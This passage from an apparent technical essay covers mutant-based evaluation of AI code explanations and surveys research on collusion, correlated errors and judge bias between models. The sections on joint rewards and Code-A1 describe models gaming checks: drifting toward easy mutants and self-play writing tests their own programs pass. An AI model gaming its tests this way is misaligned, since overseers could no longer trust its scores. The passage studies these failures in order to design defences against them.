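2. Take the target claims from a pool of explanations, because an explanation always rejects a mutant aimed at one of its own claims.
3. Reward an explanation for rejecting mutants only if it is true of the original.
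4. Give partial credit for each mutant rejected.
5. Replace mutants that every candidate explanation rejects or every candidate accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested the third step on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they stopped rewarding verification, the share of wrong outputs that the model's specifications rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%. But fewer of the specifications were provably true than before reinforcement learning began.

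One example supports partial credit. The code searches a list for a name, and its reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A rival training method gave full reward to any specification provably at least as strong as the reference. The model trained that way settled on a specification that rejected five, since a stronger one would have earned no more reward. The model rewarded for the share of wrong outputs rejected produced a specification that rejected all eight.

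The fifth step follows from their training method, which compares eight candidates for the same program and favours those that score above the group's average. A mutant that all eight reject adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The mutant may become useful again if a later version of the model starts to accept it.

Huang and colleagues made their test cases cheaply, spending about $250, or 5 cents per program, on 58,256 wrong outputs across 5,002 programs. Scoring was the larger burden, taking 47.8% of each training step. Most of that time went on compiling and verifying the specifications, while running the wrong outputs took at most 13% of the step. Prose explanations would change this breakdown, because a model would probably have to translate each new one into tests or conditions before any mutant could run.

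## When the mutant writer and the explainer share errors or incentives

So far the mutant writer has been a neutral party. That is doubtful when one model, or two close relatives, write both the mutants and the explanations, and more doubtful still when training rewards them together. People tend to call any such failure collusion, but the word covers three problems:

- Shared blind spots: both models overlook the same behaviour. If neither considers the caller's list, the explanation omits it, no mutant changes it, and the score stays high. Nobody has to gain from this.
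- A joint reward: training pays the mutant writer when the explainer does well, so easy mutants pay better than hard ones.
- Cues: something in the mutant's text, apart from its behaviour, helps the explainer see what changed.

Cues can be accidental, like the comments in ACH's mutants, but a joint reward could also reinforce any habit of the writer that happens to help the explainer. The clean-up and executed checks described earlier are the remedy for both kinds of cue, but blind spots and rewards need other remedies.

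### How a joint reward makes mutants easier

Suppose a mutant writer produces three kinds of mutant of `top_scores`. An explainer describes each mutant from scratch and succeeds if the description includes the change. The success rates below are invented.

| Mutant | Explainer succeeds | Writer's average reward, paid for success | Writer's average reward, paid for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse=True` removed | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
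| `>=` becomes `>` | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| `[:k]` becomes `[:max(k, 0)]` | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The last mutant differs from the original only when `k` is negative, because it then returns an empty list.

If the writer produces all three equally often, the explainer succeeds 55% of the time. Because training reinforces outputs that earn above-average rewards, a writer rewarded for the explainer's success produces more and more mutants without `reverse=True`. Once it produces only these, the explainer scores 95%, although it hasn't improved. This can happen without either model planning it, and checking validity doesn't prevent it, because all three mutants run and have a witness input.

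Rewarding the writer for the explainer's failures stops this drift but creates another. The mutant about negative `k` now earns the highest reward, though few readers would expect an explanation to cover that case.

### Code-A1: separate models with opposed rewards

The closest experiment concerns code and tests rather than explanations. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose the programs' bugs. The program writer corresponds roughly to an explainer and the test writer to a mutant writer.

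Earlier systems used self-play, in which one model writes both the program and its tests. If the model can read its program, it can write tests that the program is sure to pass. It loses some reward for weak testing but gains reward for a program that passes. Hiding the program while the model writes tests can prevent this, but the tests then become generic and miss bugs specific to that program.

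Code-A1 lets the test model read the program, because only the other model benefits when the program passes. Each training step works like this:

1. The code model writes eight solutions to a programming question.
2. The test model reads the question and one solution, and writes five tests, each with an input and its expected output. It does this eight times for each solution.
3. A known correct solution checks the tests. The system discards duplicates and tests that crash. If only the expected output is wrong, the system corrects it and keeps the test, but the test model gets no credit for validity.
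4. The system runs the solutions on the remaining tests and on old tests from a "Mistake Book", a store of tests that earlier solutions to the same question failed.

New failures go into the Mistake Book, and tests leave it once solutions pass them often enough. This stops the code model from forgetting how to avoid old bugs. The rewards are:

> code reward = ½ × (old pass rate + new pass rate)
>
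> difficulty = ½ × (old pass rate − new pass rate + 1)
>
> test reward = α × valid share + (1 − α) × difficulty

The old pass rate is measured on tests from the Mistake Book, and the new pass rate on the tests just written. The valid share is the fraction of new tests that pass the check in step 3. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. When the Mistake Book has no tests for a question, the code reward is the new pass rate, and difficulty is 1 minus that rate.

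An invented case shows how the incentives differ. Suppose a solution passes half of the old tests.

| New tests | Valid share | New pass rate | Code reward | Test reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.375 |

A separate test model gets more reward from the hard tests, while a single model that collected both rewards would get more from the trivial ones. Self-play systems don't necessarily add the two rewards, so the sum is only a rough guide to their incentives.

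Wang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 difficult questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct programs on three benchmarks.

| Parameters | Before training | Trained on human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

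Code-A1 came first at every size, but it led self-play by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The gap between the test models was even smaller. Their combined score, which multiplies the share of tests with correct answers by the share of mutants the tests kill, was 7.14, 15.29 and 19.74 for Code-A1 at the three sizes, against 6.76, 15.09 and 19.52 for self-play. Code-A1 scored higher because a larger share of its tests were correct. Self-play killed a larger share of mutants at all three sizes in the figures used for this score.

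In one example, the test model did learn to target a particular weakness. The code model's solution for finding three numbers with a given sum passed all the human-written tests, but it returned duplicate triples when the input contained repeated numbers. After training, the test model wrote inputs that expose this bug, such as `[-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]`.

The experiment provides limited evidence about collusion. The researchers kept the self-play model from seeing its programs when it wrote tests, to prevent collusion. They didn't train a version that could see them, so they did not measure how much harm collusion would do.

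In tests with the smallest model, hiding the programs from the separate test model lowered the code model's average from 56.95 to 55.00, below self-play. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the test model read the program, which separation makes safe, rather than from separation itself. Also with this model, setting α to 1, which rewards only validity, led the test model to settle on trivial tests even though it was separate from the code model. Setting α to 0 made training unstable, and the combined test score fell to 3.94.

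With explanations, the original program can replace the known correct solution, but someone or something still has to interpret the prose. A mutant writer with an opposed reward could earn that reward by finding mistakes in the interpretation. Code-A1 removes the incentive for easy tests, but it starts both models from the same checkpoint, so it doesn't remove their shared blind spots.

### AdverTest: opposed agents without training

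*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets two agents against each other through prompts alone. In its tool, AdverTest, one agent writes tests and the other writes one-line mutants. The test agent receives the mutants that survived and tries to kill them. The mutant agent then receives the survivors and a list of lines that no test runs, and writes more mutants in those places. After the initial tests and mutants, the agents take five turns in total, ending with the test agent.

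Using DeepSeek-V3.2, AdverTest detected 66.6% of 200 real Java bugs from Defects4J. HITS, the best competing tool based on a language model, detected 61.4%, and EvoSuite, which searches for tests without a language model, detected 44.4%. The gap between AdverTest and HITS was wider with a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, with which AdverTest detected 57.1% and HITS 33.9%. About 90% of AdverTest's mutants compiled, and 3.45% were equivalent.

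The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the tool on a sample of 50 bugs:

| Version of AdverTest | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 54% |
| Mutants from Major, a fixed-operator tool | 46% |
| Test agent told that mutants survived, but not which | 40% |
| Feedback about unexecuted lines only | 34% |
| No exchange between the agents | 26% |

The exchange between the agents mattered much more than the source of the mutants. Replacing the model-written mutants with Major's lost only four of the 50 bugs.

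Both agents ran on the same model. They had no joint reward, because nobody trained the model on the results, but blind spots remained. When the researchers adapted AdverTest to Python, the mutant agent was told to find weaknesses, yet it kept mutating the same few lines and skipped many others that the tests ran. Adding a rule to request mutants on the skipped lines raised detection from 7 of 12 bugs to 11. At least one of the added mutants changed code that existed only in the corrected version, so the result may slightly overstate the improvement.

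### Different models, same mistakes

Using a second model helps less than expected, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using better models may therefore not solve the problem.

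Some of that agreement arises only because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how often other models chose each wrong answer to a question. After the correction, pairs among the 38 models still shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

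Similar studies of programs go back to 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million random tests, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if failures were independent. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes smaller.

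Changing the agent reduced identical failures only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the benefit of having several models. They took five solutions to a problem and let the majority decide each output. Solutions from a mix of models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that voting would have produced if the solutions had failed independently, and solutions from one model achieved 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so giving one model two roles is unlikely to make it two independent checkers. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs at the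 limits of what a problem allows. Many good mutants concern edge cases, including a score equal to `floor`.

One model's output can also mislead the next. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had models write tests for programs containing the models' own mistakes. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help. A mutant writer that reads the explanation first may similarly adopt its misreadings. The writer has to see a claim to target it, but untargeted mutants should come from a writer that has seen only the program.

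### Judges that favour their own family

Using a model to judge whether the explanation fits can add further bias. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check solutions to mathematical, logical and factual problems. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Accuracy improved most when a model from another family checked the solutions.

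Judges may also prefer their own style. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used judges from four model families to compare answers in pairs. The judges never compared their own answers, only those of a smaller or larger model in the same family and those of other families. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for human ratings of quality. Judges gave more support to text they could predict more easily, which accounted for much of the effect.

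Earlier measurements probably exaggerated judges' bias towards their own answers. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated bias from this uncertainty by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often preferred that one too. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments, and only about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant. The judge's verdict is still wrong, whichever the cause. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), which included programming tasks, likewise found that judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on problems they could not solve, and that longer reasoning reduced the error.

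Hiding the explainer's name is not enough to stop a judge from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. The bias may come from the style of the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of items, so the selections had no writing style. When the judges didn't know who had made each selection, they no longer favoured their own. Rewriting explanations as short, uniform claims before judging might therefore help, though nobody seems to have tested this on explanations of code.

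These studies suggest that two models from the same family provide a weaker check than two from different families, and that neither pair is independent. An evaluator who must use one family to write both the explanations and the mutants should at least take the judge from another family, or replace the judge with executed tests.

### Crossing two writers with two explainers

An evaluator can look for favouritism by having two models each write a set of mutants and then explain both sets. The invented scores below show the percentage of valid mutants that each explainer described correctly.

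| | Explained by model A | Explained by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants written by model A | 92 | 78 |
| Mutants written by model B | 80 | 90 |

Matched pairs average 91 and mixed pairs average 79, so the gap is 12 points.

Comparing all four cells is important because A's 14-point lead over B on model A's mutants might only mean that A is the better explainer. If A were 5 points better on everybody's mutants, both of its scores would rise by 5, the matched and mixed averages would each rise by 2.5, and the gap between them would stay the same. The gap also stays the same if one writer's mutants are easier for both explainers by the same amount.

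Awuni and colleagues show that a partial comparison can mislead. When they compared each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, Qwen appeared strongly biased (16.0 points) and Yi appeared unbiased (−0.4), because Qwen's answers were better than Yi's. When they compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, both families had an advantage of 7.6 points.

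Even a gap calculated from all four cells can have several causes:

- Each explainer may be good at the kinds of fault that its own model tends to write. If model A mostly writes boundary mutants and explains boundaries well, its high score is real but narrow. Comparing scores within each kind of fault would show this.
- Each model may write valid mutants only for programs it understands, and it will probably explain those programs well too. The evaluator can restrict the comparison to programs for which both writers succeeded.
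- A model may find code in its own style easier to read. Converting all the mutants to a standard layout with neutral names reduces this, and it also removes some cues.
- The judge may favour particular pairs, especially if the evaluator uses a different judge for each explainer.
- The gap may be chance. With 100 independent mutants in each cell, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19 points. With 20, it includes zero.

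The absence of a gap proves little, because if both models overlook changes to the caller's list, neither writes a mutant about them and all four scores are high. Drift towards obvious mutants can also go unnoticed, because they are easier for every explainer. To detect this drift, the evaluator needs to test the explainer on a fixed set of mutants that the writer in training cannot influence. If scores rise on the writer's new mutants but not on the fixed set, the new mutants have probably become easier.

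### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Running a witness input stops the mutant writer from getting credit for a change that exists only in a comment or never affects the output. But this check shows only that behaviour changed, so the obvious mutant without `reverse=True` and the obscure one involving negative `k` both pass.

Drawing some of the mutants, perhaps a fifth, at random from those made by fixed operators gives the evaluator mutants that no model chose. The operators reach lines that a model might miss, and they can supply the fixed set needed to detect drift. However, an explainer in training can learn to describe whatever the operators change, whether or not a reader needs to know it. Using some operators only for evaluation would reveal this problem, but it wouldn't help with faults that no operator can make, such as an added call to `set`.

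Using real bugs from a project's history removes the need for a mutant writer. The evaluator treats the corrected version as the original and the version with the bug as the mutant. But an explainer may have memorized the bugs. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that when seven models, up to GPT-4o, completed code at places where programmers had once made mistakes, 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to the historical ones. Bugs fixed after the model's training data ends are safer, but they are even scarcer than other real bugs. Chang and colleagues used only 12 in their Python experiment.

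A separate mutant writer with an opposed reward has no incentive to write easy mutants. If it also comes from another model family, it should share somewhat fewer blind spots with the explainer. Tieman and Markou's results suggest that choosing a model that writes differently from the explainer works better than choosing by company name. They measured how differently two models write by compressing their answers together, since similar texts compress well as a pair. The excess of shared failures was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones.

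Obscure mutants are a harder problem. A writer rewarded for defeating the explainer gains most from mutants that no explanation rejects, and some of those will concern behaviour that no useful explanation would mention. The evaluator could count a mutant only if at least one explanation of reasonable length rejects it, but that would also discard mutants that expose an omission common to all the explanations.

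Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *CoSPlay*, where one model writes both the programs and the tests, with no correct solution to check them against. If every program fails a test, the test may be wrong, or it may have found a bug that all the programs share. Their system eventually replaces such tests, on the grounds that they are more likely to be wrong.

With explanations, a person can check whether the changed behaviour could affect anyone in a sample of the mutants that nothing rejects. For the mutant about negative `k`, this depends on the callers. The explanation can leave out negative values if callers always pass a constant such as 10, but it should cover them if callers calculate `k` by subtracting one count from another, because the result may well be negative.
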